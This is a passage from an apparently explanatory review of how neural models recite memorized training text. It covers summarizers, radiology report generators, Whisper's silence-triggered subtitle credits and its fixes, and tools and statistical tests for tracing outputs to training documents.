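Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because formulaic summaries are easier to predict even for a model that has not seen their exact wording. Choubey and colleagues therefore also trained BART on subsets of the data in which no four-word sequence occurred more than a set number of times. With a limit of two, only 44,000 of XSum's 204,000 training examples remained. On the least familiar summaries, models trained with the strictest limits still scored up to 95% as high as models trained on all the data. The excluded, more repetitive examples mainly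 helped with summaries that resembled them.

More repetition also led the models to supply more names and other details from memory. The researchers counted an entity, such as a person, place or date, as remembered if it appeared in both the model's summary and the reference summary but not in the article. On XSum, more repetition also reduced the share of entities in the summaries that came from the article. A small dataset of chat summaries, which had little repetition to begin with, did not show the same pattern.

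By this definition, a remembered entity matches the reference, so it raises the model's score. Choubey and colleagues tested whether the models were using the article at all by changing an entity in it. Models trained on more repetitive data were more likely to write the entity from their training data instead of the changed one.

Details memorized from training data can be wrong when the article is about a new event. Choubey and colleagues gave three models trained on XSum an article about a witness in the congressional investigation of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. All three wrote about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, which XSum's training summaries mention several times.

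Limiting repetition helped modestly in a manual comparison, in which three authors read summaries of 100 recent CNN articles. The XSum model trained with a limit of 25 invented fewer facts than the model trained on everything for 17% of the articles, and more for 13%. After the models were further trained to rank candidate summaries, the figures were 19% and 7%.

### References to things the model cannot see

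Memorized phrases are a particular problem when the training summaries contain information that the input lacks. In an audit of three datasets, *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) found that 55% of XSum's reference summaries were incomplete or contained entities or claims missing from the article, compared with 18% for CNN and Daily Mail. A model can only learn to produce details that aren't in the article by guessing or remembering. XSum is also very regular, and *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (2022) points out that a model can reproduce its patterns without being able to fill in the details correctly.

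Chest X-ray reports show the same problem. Radiologists often compare a new image with an earlier one and write, for example, "cardiac size is unchanged". A model that learns from these reports but sees only the new image will write such comparisons too, even if the patient has never had another scan. The phrase is misleading, and the reader can't tell from it whether the heart is a normal size.

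In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found at least one of 18 words associated with comparison in 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. This figure overestimates how many reports make comparisons, since "change" also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes". They trained a model to delete the comparisons, and it reduced the number of these words in the collection by 68.3%.

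They then retrained a report system on the edited collection, and its reports came slightly closer to those of experts. But they didn't count how often the system still mentioned earlier scans. The system also builds its reports from existing reports and sentences instead of writing new ones, so it can't output a phrase that has been deleted from the collection.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, worked with a model that writes its own text. They used GPT-4 to remove mentions of earlier scans from 19,806 training reports, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the edited reports alone. They trained three other copies on pairs of original and edited reports, to make the edited version more probable and the original less probable. These three differed in how much weight the training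 gave to the lines that mentioned an earlier scan.

| Model | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with at least one such line | Reports with a major error, out of 33 that experts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Edited reports only | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Pairs, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Pairs, these lines weighted double | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
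| Pairs, only these lines counted | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

Training on pairs reduced the number of such lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The largest reduction came with more major errors, although 33 reports are too few to measure the increase precisely. The first two columns rely on a keyword search, which found somewhat more mentions than the experts did.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem, because fine-tuning on the edited reports hardly changed the number of lines referring to an earlier scan. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of these references from the edited reports. The researchers estimate that 23,169 such lines remained, or about 1.2 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, so it may have reproduced the rate in its training data. A fair test would need reports with no such lines.

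### Current models

Salkar, Choubey, Keleg and their colleagues all used BART, T5 or Pegasus, which are far smaller and older than today's leading models. Forced length is probably less of a problem now, because a chat model asked for 500 words can still write its end token early unless the software blocks it.

Unsupported text remains a concern in summaries by large language models. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) examines summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians. It uses two sets of errors, one that arose naturally and one that the researchers provoked by removing facts from the conversations. A detector's performance on the provoked errors did not reliably predict its performance on the natural ones.

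Detectors of this kind identify statements that the conversation doesn't support, but they don't show where those statements come from. If a summary mentions a medicine that nobody discussed, the model may have recited a standard clinical note, guessed from the symptoms or misread the conversation. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the summary with the model's training data, which few developers publish.

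## What happens in speech recognition?

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any words in the output come from the model. This makes hallucinations easier to identify than in a summary or translation, which always has some legitimate content and leaves the reader to work out which sentences the input supports. The sound can still influence the hallucinated words, and the result may not look like recitation. For example, in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

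Nearly all the research concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and which is still the most widely used open recognizer. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper large-v3, roughly eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

### How silence comes to produce credits

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying transcripts. Radford, Kim and colleagues cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Subtitlers often add a credit at the end of a file, timed to appear over closing music or silence. The model therefore learns from the last segment of such a video to write a credit when nobody is speaking.

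A commenter in the online discussion Healy quotes proposed this explanation, and examples from many languages fit it. Silence produces "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic and a reminder to like and subscribe in Romanian. Zolkepli's examples include the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reports that Whisper added YouTube-style sign-offs to an Ethiopian television news broadcast from 2011. A general knowledge of Arabic would not make a model produce a particular translator's name, so at least some of these lines must come from particular files. OpenAI has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can count the credits in it.

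Whisper starts a transcript with a language marker, but it learned to write a no-speech marker instead when a segment contains no speech. If a user sets the language to German, the software inserts the German marker itself and the model continues from there. Suppose the training data held 10,000 German segments without speech, of which 9,700 had the no-speech marker, 200 had the ZDF credit and 100 had other text. The model would learn to give the no-speech marker a probability of 97%. After an inserted German marker, only the 300 segments with text are relevant, so the credit's probability would be 200/300, or 67%. The counts are invented and the explanation is inferred from the training format, but the effect would be the same as when software blocks a summarizer's end token.

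The software also checks the probability of the no-speech marker. As Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, it discards a segment's text only if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1. The second condition means a typical probability of less than 0.37 per token. Recited text usually has much higher token probabilities, so a memorized credit can stay in the transcript even when the no-speech probability is high.

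Radford and colleagues corrected a similar error while developing Whisper. Many training transcripts name the speaker, but the audio rarely reveals the name, so early versions of the model guessed. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speaker names stopped this. The researchers also removed near-duplicate transcripts, but this would presumably miss a credit that thousands of otherwise different transcripts share.

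### How often Whisper writes text when nobody speaks

Barański and colleagues ran 301,317 recordings without speech through Whisper large-v3, which produced text for 40.3% of them. Two phrases made up about 35% of those transcripts, and "thank you" was the more common of the two. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit from a website where volunteers subtitle videos, made up 0.46%, or roughly 560 transcripts.

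The rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Three studies tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output as an error and found text for 99.97% of the clips. Aparin and colleagues counted only clips whose text the software would keep under its two-part rule and found 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala relied on the no-speech probability alone, which discards more text, and found 76.08%. The rate also depends on whether punctuation counts as output. On 42 clips of quiet background noise, Zolkepli got some output every time but words for only 61.9%.

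Much of this text is too short to count as recitation. In Wang and colleagues' test, the whole transcript was "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. A stray "so" shows which word the model tends to output when the audio contains little information. The Amara credit is much better evidence of a memorized passage because it is longer and names a particular organization.

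Wang and colleagues also tested a different type of recognizer, CTC (connectionist temporal classification), which wrote text for only 13.52% of the clips. A CTC model predicts the output for each short stretch of audio without using the words it has already written, so it lacks the feedback that keeps a recitation going. This fits the idea that recitation occurs when a model's prior outweighs weak input, but the two recognizers were also trained on different data.

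### Deleting known phrases

Barański and colleagues use the name "bag of hallucinations" for their list of stock outputs to delete. By Zolkepli's count, the list has 294 phrases, which they selected from a full tally of 30,407.

The usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "The museum opens at nine" and the transcript adds "thanks for watching", the rate is 3/5, or 60%. Deleting the phrase brings it to zero. Barański and colleagues found that deleting the listed phrases lowered the word error rate on speech they had mixed with other sounds.

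A list can't remove phrases that aren't on it. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list, the share of UrbanSound8K clips with text fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%. On ESC-50, another collection of everyday sounds, it fell from 44.25% to 38.75%. These results probably underestimate what the original list can do, because they compiled theirs from just 1,200 clips. Running a speech detector first and giving Whisper only the parts that contained speech worked far better, bringing the average rate over three collections to 5.24%. Some detectors are less reliable, though, and Wang and colleagues cite one that classified only 61% of ESC-50 clips correctly.

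Deleting listed phrases can also remove words that someone really said. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), Jasiński, Barański and colleagues tested whether listed phrases could be used to detect invented text in transcripts of real speech. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.78 when they flagged a phrase only if it was missing from the correct transcript, but this requires already having the transcript that Whisper is meant to produce. A detector that used Whisper's hidden states reached 0.85 without a correct transcript.

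Zolkepli's results show why the list does so much worse on speech. On real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on his much longer list, compared with about 18–22% on clips with speech from the same collection. He concludes that a list works only once the user knows that a clip is blank, but a user who knows that can discard the whole transcript.

### Inventions in real speech

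In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper on nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They split the audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the segments overall, 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The researchers judged that 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim of authority.

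Some of Whisper's additions were stock phrases, such as "Thank you for watching!" after "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." Most were not recognizable boilerplate. Only 8% of the affected transcripts contained thanks to viewers, links to websites or other language typical of a video presenter, and even these included inventions such as the address SnowBibbleDog.com. After a remark about bread and peanut butter, Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" in one run and a different cooking instruction in the next. It was evidently generating text in the style of a recipe without reciting a particular one.

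The detection method was also more likely to catch free invention than recitation. Koenecke and colleagues transcribed every segment twice, in April and May 2023, and checked by hand only the segments where the two transcripts differed. They acknowledge that this misses inventions that came out the same both times. A memorized credit is more likely than a free invention to appear in both transcripts, so the 1.4% probably undercounts recitation in particular.

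One study suggests that pauses trigger invented text, since 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But the measured effect was modest. In the study's statistical model, increasing the share of audio without voice from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3. Having aphasia and saying more words were also associated with higher odds.

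When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 affected segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies did so for none of the 187, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This comparison was unfair to Whisper, because the researchers had selected segments on which it had failed.

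Later work shows that other recognizers invent text too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognizers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. They selected the 3,611 clips on which the recognizers disagreed most, and trained listeners marked any words that matched nothing in the audio. Each recognizer invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the clips for their difficulty.

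On average, each recognizer's ten most frequent inventions made up 55% of all its inventions. Most were short, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". "Ahead" and "question" were also common, perhaps because people on earnings calls so often say "go ahead" and "next question". If so, the recognizers were producing words that were likely in that setting, and such words can recur even if no passage was memorized.

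### Training on silence and on spoken phrases

An obvious remedy is to train Whisper further on recordings without speech, with an empty transcript as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues did this with 105 hours of noise and music. When they trained the whole decoder, the part of Whisper that writes the text, the model produced text for only 0.01% of UrbanSound8K clips. But its word error rate on clear English speech rose from 2% to 100%, which is the rate a model would get if it wrote nothing.

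If every training transcript is empty, the model can minimize its loss by ending its output immediately for any audio, without learning to tell speech from silence. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by training only three of the 20 attention heads in each layer. They identified these three by switching heads off and counting how often Whisper still produced text. The error on city noise fell to 15.51%, while the word error rate rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

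Neither test shows whether the model can still transcribe "thank you for watching" when someone says it, so Zolkepli measured both abilities. He merged existing lists of Whisper's hallucinations into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. That number overstates Whisper's stock phrases, because about 35,600 entries had appeared only once and many were fragments of garbled transcripts. He kept 3,882 that had appeared at least twice and generated recordings of them with speech synthesis. After quality checks, he had 29,112 clips in 83 languages and set aside 6,267 of them for testing.

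He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 different ways, each with and without the spoken phrases. Both versions trained on noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, along with some ordinary speech. Without the phrases, 77% of the training transcripts were empty, so a model could do fairly well by favouring empty output regardless of the audio. With them, 47% were empty, and the phrases that the model had to suppress over noise were sometimes correct, so it had to use the audio to get both cases right.

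Adding the spoken phrases made the model write words less often on recordings with no voice in 31 of the 33 pairs, and it made the model better at recovering spoken phrases in 32. The table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli considers best. Character error rate is calculated like word error rate, but over characters instead of words.

| | Voice-free recordings for which it wrote words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, average of 58 languages |
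|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

In this pair, as in one other, the model trained without the phrases wrote less over noise, partly because it failed to transcribe real speech. The model trained with the phrases recovered more phrases than the original Whisper and wrote far less over noise. It produced words for one of the 42 clips of quiet background noise (2.4%), compared with 26 (61.9%) for the original.

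The problem remained on 47.8% of the other voice-free recordings. These 4,421 clips were unusually hard because Zolkepli had collected most of them by searching for audio in which a speech detector found no speech but large-v3 wrote words. That selection largely explains the original model's 99.9%. All the fine-tuned models also made more errors than the original in other languages.

The experiment doesn't fully establish that the model needs training audio of these particular phrases. Adding them also gave it 22,845 more examples of speech, and ordinary sentences might have helped as well. A third set of models trained with the same number of ordinary sentences would settle this. The improved recovery may also partly reflect training on synthetic voices, because the test phrases were also synthetic.

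Zolkepli got better results when he adjusted the MLPs as well as the attention weights. With the spoken phrases included, the model produced fewer words on voice-free recordings in all 15 comparisons. This fits evidence from language models that MLPs hold much of the memorized text. But Wang and colleagues got a large reduction from attention heads alone, and the two studies used such different training data and test clips that comparing them can't show which part of the network matters more.

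Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other recognizers, usually after filtering out text that Whisper made up. Zolkepli argues that these recognizers still make up text because the filter also removes the examples that could teach them when to output nothing. He did not test any of them, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Changing hidden states while Whisper runs

Three studies from 2026 leave Whisper's weights alone and alter its hidden states during transcription. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala recorded the decoder's hidden states on clips without speech. They compared clips for which Whisper wrote text with clips it correctly left blank, and found up to four directions, depending on the model's size, in which the hidden states differed most. They then removed that part of each hidden state h:

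h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. If a hidden state were just (3, 4) and the only direction were (1, 0), α = 1 would change the state to (0, 4). The "always-on" version applied this removal to every recording. The "gated" version applied it only if Whisper had first given the no-speech marker a probability of at least 0.05.

Aparin and colleagues worked on Whisper's encoder, which processes the audio before the decoder writes anything. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state with a few active features out of thousands. They then strengthened or weakened the ten features most closely linked to invented text.

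The table compares these methods with the fine-tuning by Wang and colleagues, all on large-v3. The starting rates differ because the studies counted errors differently.

| Method | UrbanSound8K clips counted as errors | Word error rate, clear English speech |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning three heads per layer (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Encoder features, one layer (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
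| Encoder features, two layers (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Decoder directions, gated (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Decoder directions, always on (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

The stronger interventions on hidden states suppress more invented text but also damage real transcripts more. The always-on version discarded 10.5% of the clear speech clips as silence, and the gated version discarded 2.9%. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of a smaller model, Whisper small, shows that the damage can increase abruptly. A moderate change to the features cut false detections of speech by 70% and raised the word error rate from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the change almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

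English tests can also miss damage to recognition in other languages. The two-layer method raised the character error rate on one Chinese test from 10.5% to 66.2%. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to training the autoencoder without Chinese speech.

So far these methods offer little advantage over a good speech detector. Across three sound collections, the gated method left text on 4.09% of clips on average, compared with 5.24% for the detector. But the gated method's word error rate on clear speech was 6.17%, compared with 2.67% for the detector, which discarded no speech clips. None of the three studies tested whether Whisper could still transcribe its stock phrases when someone spoke them. The English speech tests consisted mostly of audiobooks, in which "thanks for watching" is unlikely to occur.

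## How can an output be traced to a training document?

Outsiders can only infer that Whisper's subtitle credits come from its training data, because OpenAI has not released that data. Some language model developers publish their training data, and software can search all of it for the words of a suspicious output. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording there, but only further checks can rule out that it copied the words from its input or produced them by chance.

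### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. A suffix array is a list of all the positions in a text, in alphabetical order of what follows, from each position to the end. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use the string "aabaca" as an example. If we number its letters from 1, the suffix array is 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5:

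| Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 1 | aabaca |
| 2 | abaca |
| 4 | aca |
| 3 | baca |
| 5 | ca |

All occurrences of a sequence are next to each other in this list. The letter "a", for instance, occurs four times and takes up the first four rows. To count a sequence's occurrences, the software finds the first and last rows that begin with it by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In a list of a trillion entries, finding each row takes about 40 steps.

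The list also gives the longest match for text that doesn't occur in full. "Abacus" would belong between "abaca" and "aca", sharing four letters with the first and one with the second. Sorting puts the closest matches next to each other, so no other row can share more than four letters, and "abac" is the longest opening of "abacus" that occurs anywhere in the string.

The search engine infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. Its index of a 1.4-trillion-token collection took about two days to build on one large machine and takes up 10 terabytes. It counts the occurrences of a sequence in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the sequence is.

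*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to show people where the wording of a chatbot's reply occurs in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace looks up the text from each token to the end of the reply, and the neighbouring rows in the index give the longest match that starts at that token. Tracing an average reply of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

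### From matches to documents

SimpleTrace adapts this method to large batches of text. Barmina and colleagues built it for the experiment in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, which compared how often different kinds of prompt lead to recitation. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest match starting at each token of the output, and drops matches that lie inside another match or have fewer than four tokens.
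2. It keeps the matches made up of the least common tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the output, so it keeps six for an output of 120 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches if the combined text also occurs in the training data.

In the second step, SimpleTrace ranks the matches by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens. Four tokens that each make up 0.01% of the training data score 10⁻¹⁶, so they rank as rarer than seven tokens that each make up 1% and score 10⁻¹⁴. The score doesn't depend on how often the whole passage occurs. This helps with finding boilerplate, because a long licence notice ranks as rare even if it appears in a million documents.

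The condition in the fourth step prevents false matches. Suppose an output contains "reply in confidence to the editor". One document may contain "reply in confidence" and another "in confidence to the editor", while no document contains the whole phrase. OLMoTrace would still merge the two shorter phrases. It also ends every match at a full stop, whereas SimpleTrace can match a notice across several sentences.

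Barmina and colleagues tested SimpleTrace on 360 passages from the training data, and it retrieved the original document for 357. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the random selection missed the original. Boilerplate will usually occur in that many documents, so the number of copies is more informative than any one document the tool displays.

Exact search works less well when the output changes some of the source's words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer came first in the results. OLMoTrace did well on windows of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but fell far behind another method on windows of more than 15 tokens. A template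 with new names in its slots should cause the same problem.

### How long must a match be?

Short matches are common even in text that no model wrote. Barmina and colleagues also traced their own prompts, which were ordinary sentences that did not appear in full in the training data. The longest match in each prompt averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, depending on the collection, and the longest overall was 49 tokens. Since the prompts averaged 11 to 15 tokens, about half of a typical sentence matched text in the training data. Longer texts can contain longer chance matches.

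Even so, long chance matches are rare. If a fluent model that was not trained on a passage gives each token in it a probability of 0.7, it will reproduce the next 10 tokens about 3% of the time, but the next 50 only once in 56 million attempts.

The Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues shows the same pattern in a real model. With 10-token continuations, OLMo 2 32B reproduced passages newer than its training data about a quarter as often as passages from that data, so about a quarter of the apparent recitation was not evidence of memorization. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced only one of the newer passages, and it had already seen that text in training.

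The newer passages in this test are negative controls, texts that the model can't have memorized but that go through exactly the same procedure. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal rule. They score a passage by the probability that the model writes it after its own opening, score N controls in the same way, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

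If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A passage the model had never seen would rank that high at most 0.5% of the time, provided the controls are comparable.

This rule detects more memorization with longer continuations, although the model reproduces fewer of them. To keep false alarms rare, Cooper and colleagues had to require a probability of more than 0.95 for 10-token continuations, but only 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. At a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, they could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token continuations to memorization, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

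Controls can also show that a test is faulty. One earlier method counts a text as memorized if researchers can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. Hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about the shots you don't take passes this test on Llama 2 13B. But Cooper and colleagues also found such a prompt for a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

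### Text that is easy to predict

A long match is good evidence only if its tokens are hard to guess. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many models could do without having seen the whole sequence. Repetition also makes tokens easy to guess. A model that fills a page with "lorem ipsum" must have learned the phrase somewhere, but after writing it once it can copy its own output. SimpleTrace therefore leaves out loops when it counts long matches. After everyday prompts, 130 of the Comma model's outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, and in 36 of them the only such matches were loops.

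Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure, contextual memorization, that corrects for predictability. For a text s,

mem(s) = (L_out − L_in) / L_out

L_in is the model's loss on s when s is in the training data. L_out is the lowest loss the model reaches on s during training when s is left out. If a newsletter notice has an L_out of 0.50 and an L_in of 0.05, its score is 0.9. If a counting sequence has a loss of 0.02 in both cases, its score is zero.

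The measure uses the lowest loss reached by a model trained without s because that model first gets better at predicting s, as it learns the language, and then gets worse, as it memorizes other texts. Counterfactual memorization compares the two models at the same point in training, so it would count some of that later decline as memorization of s. In their main experiments, Ghosh and colleagues also left out every exact copy of s. This suits boilerplate better than removing one copy out of thousands, though near-duplicates would still lower L_out.

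The drawback is that each text requires another training run. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by substituting unseen strings of the same frequency, but mainly in artificial languages whose grammar they wrote themselves. Finding a text that is equally easy to learn is much harder in ordinary language.

The prior-aware measure of Tiwari and colleagues needs only the finished model. It divides a passage's probability after its own prefix by its average probability after random prefixes. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. If the name has a probability of 0.8 after this prefix and 0.4 on average, the ratio is only 2. In a small test with 50 phrases from Wikipedia, the ratio correlated fairly well (0.71) with counterfactual memorization.

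This ratio is still high for counting, even though the model can work out the next numbers. For example, "501, 502, 503" is very likely after "498, 499, 500" and very unlikely after a random prefix. The ratio corrects for wording that is common everywhere, whereas the contextual measure also corrects for wording that follows from a pattern.

### Text that a search does not find

A model can also reproduce a text that appears to be missing from its training data. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took texts that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the texts when the researchers removed only exact copies, compared with about 1% when they removed everything that shared even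 a short run of tokens with those texts.

A second experiment used a text the model had never seen, such as a news report about a 100-metre race, and scrambled it by changing capitalization and replacing tokens until no short run of tokens matched the original. After brief fine-tuning on scrambled versions, the model could write the original correctly, even though an exact search of the fine-tuning data would have found no match for it.

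Liu attributes the completions in the first experiment to near-duplicates that the filter missed and to ordinary generalization. Cooper and colleagues argue that such results don't show recitation to be an unreliable sign of memorization, because a model trained on a near-duplicate has effectively seen the text. Research on mosaic memory supports this view, since near-duplicates that differ by only a few words contribute almost as much to memorization as exact copies. If a search for exact matches finds nothing, a second search should therefore allow for small changes.

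### A dispute over recalled books

Researchers disagree about how much of a book a model can recall, and match length and the need for controls are central to the dispute. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning on other books.

The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary about half as long as each excerpt. They fine-tuned the models to expand such summaries into the original text, then gave them summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, with 100 attempts per excerpt. They first removed any five-word run that was also in the prompt, then counted a word in the book as recalled if it was part of a run of at least five words that appeared in any attempt for any excerpt.

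Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five words are far too few. The usual standard is 50 tokens, or about 37 words of ordinary prose. The 100 attempts also produce roughly a hundred times as much text as the book contains, which gives short phrases many chances to match.

The summary in the prompt can also cause false matches, because it supplies the names, events and order of the passage. In Cooper's invented example, a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" may match the book for eight words without having memorized any of it. The trimming step doesn't catch this, because the summary and the output share no five consecutive words.

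Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are real recitation, but disputes the recall percentages. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported recall was between 20% and 51%, although no single attempt matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

The breakdown by length now included in the paper largely supports the first objection. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, they recalled 48.5% of a book on average. But 76.6% of the recalled words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, so these long runs covered roughly 3% of an average book. The results for a few books are much stronger. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, which no plausible rearrangement of a summary could explain.

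Liu and colleagues also tested whether excerpts with more revealing summaries led to more recall, and found almost no correlation. But they measured recall by each excerpt's longest match, so the test reveals little about the short matches that Cooper suspects. Two other checks compared the books with unrelated books and with text written for those unrelated books, and both found match rates well below those in the main results. These checks measure how often stock phrases coincide, but they can't detect rearrangement, because the prompts described different books.

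Some of the long matches are also hard to attribute to the prompt because they came from a different part of the book than the summary described. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words. One excerpt of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. This resembles misplaced boilerplate, since the model writes a stored passage that the prompt did not describe. The misplaced excerpts tended to be similar in meaning to the prompt.

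The researchers could largely settle how much of the score comes from memorization by repeating the test on books published after the models were trained, with the same fine-tuning, kind of summaries and matching rule. If new books by the same authors scored 30%, memorization would explain only about 18 of the 48.5 percentage points. If they scored 5%, most of the original claim would stand.

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on machine-written stories instead of real books. GPT-4o's recall of *The Handmaid's Tale* was then 19.4%, which they treat as close to no extraction. Cooper objects that they can't count the same percentage as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results. Recall was 6.3% before any fine-tuning, and the longest match was 18 words both times, so the percentage can triple while the longest match stays the same. This control also varied only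 the fine-tuning data, so a control that varies whether the model had seen the book is still missing.

Clean controls are hard to find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that it is often difficult to be certain a text was not in the training data. Even a new book may quote old text. When Cooper and colleagues used the recent novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as a control for *The Hunger Games*, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

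### Tracing one summary

In an invented example, a user asks a model to summarize an article about repairs to a canal lock. The summary has 120 tokens, and the last 55 are an invitation to sign up for a Saturday newsletter, with instructions for unsubscribing. A search finds those 55 tokens, word for word, in 800 training documents.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The match has 55 tokens. No other match in the summary has more than nine. | Too long for chance, unless the text is predictable |
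| Input | The article never mentions a newsletter and shares no run of more than three words with the notice. | Neither copied nor rearranged from the input |
| Predictability | The notice contains no loop or number series. Given its first five tokens, the model assigns the other 50 a probability of 0.36. The highest figure for 999 similar notices written after the model's training is 10⁻⁹. | Memorized (p = 1/1,000) |
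| Task | The user asked what the article was about. | Out of place |

The checks show that the model recited a memorized notice in error. Each could have led to a different conclusion. If the notice had been at the foot of the article, the model would only have copied an irrelevant part of its input. The same recitation would have been a good answer if the user had asked for a standard newsletter footer.

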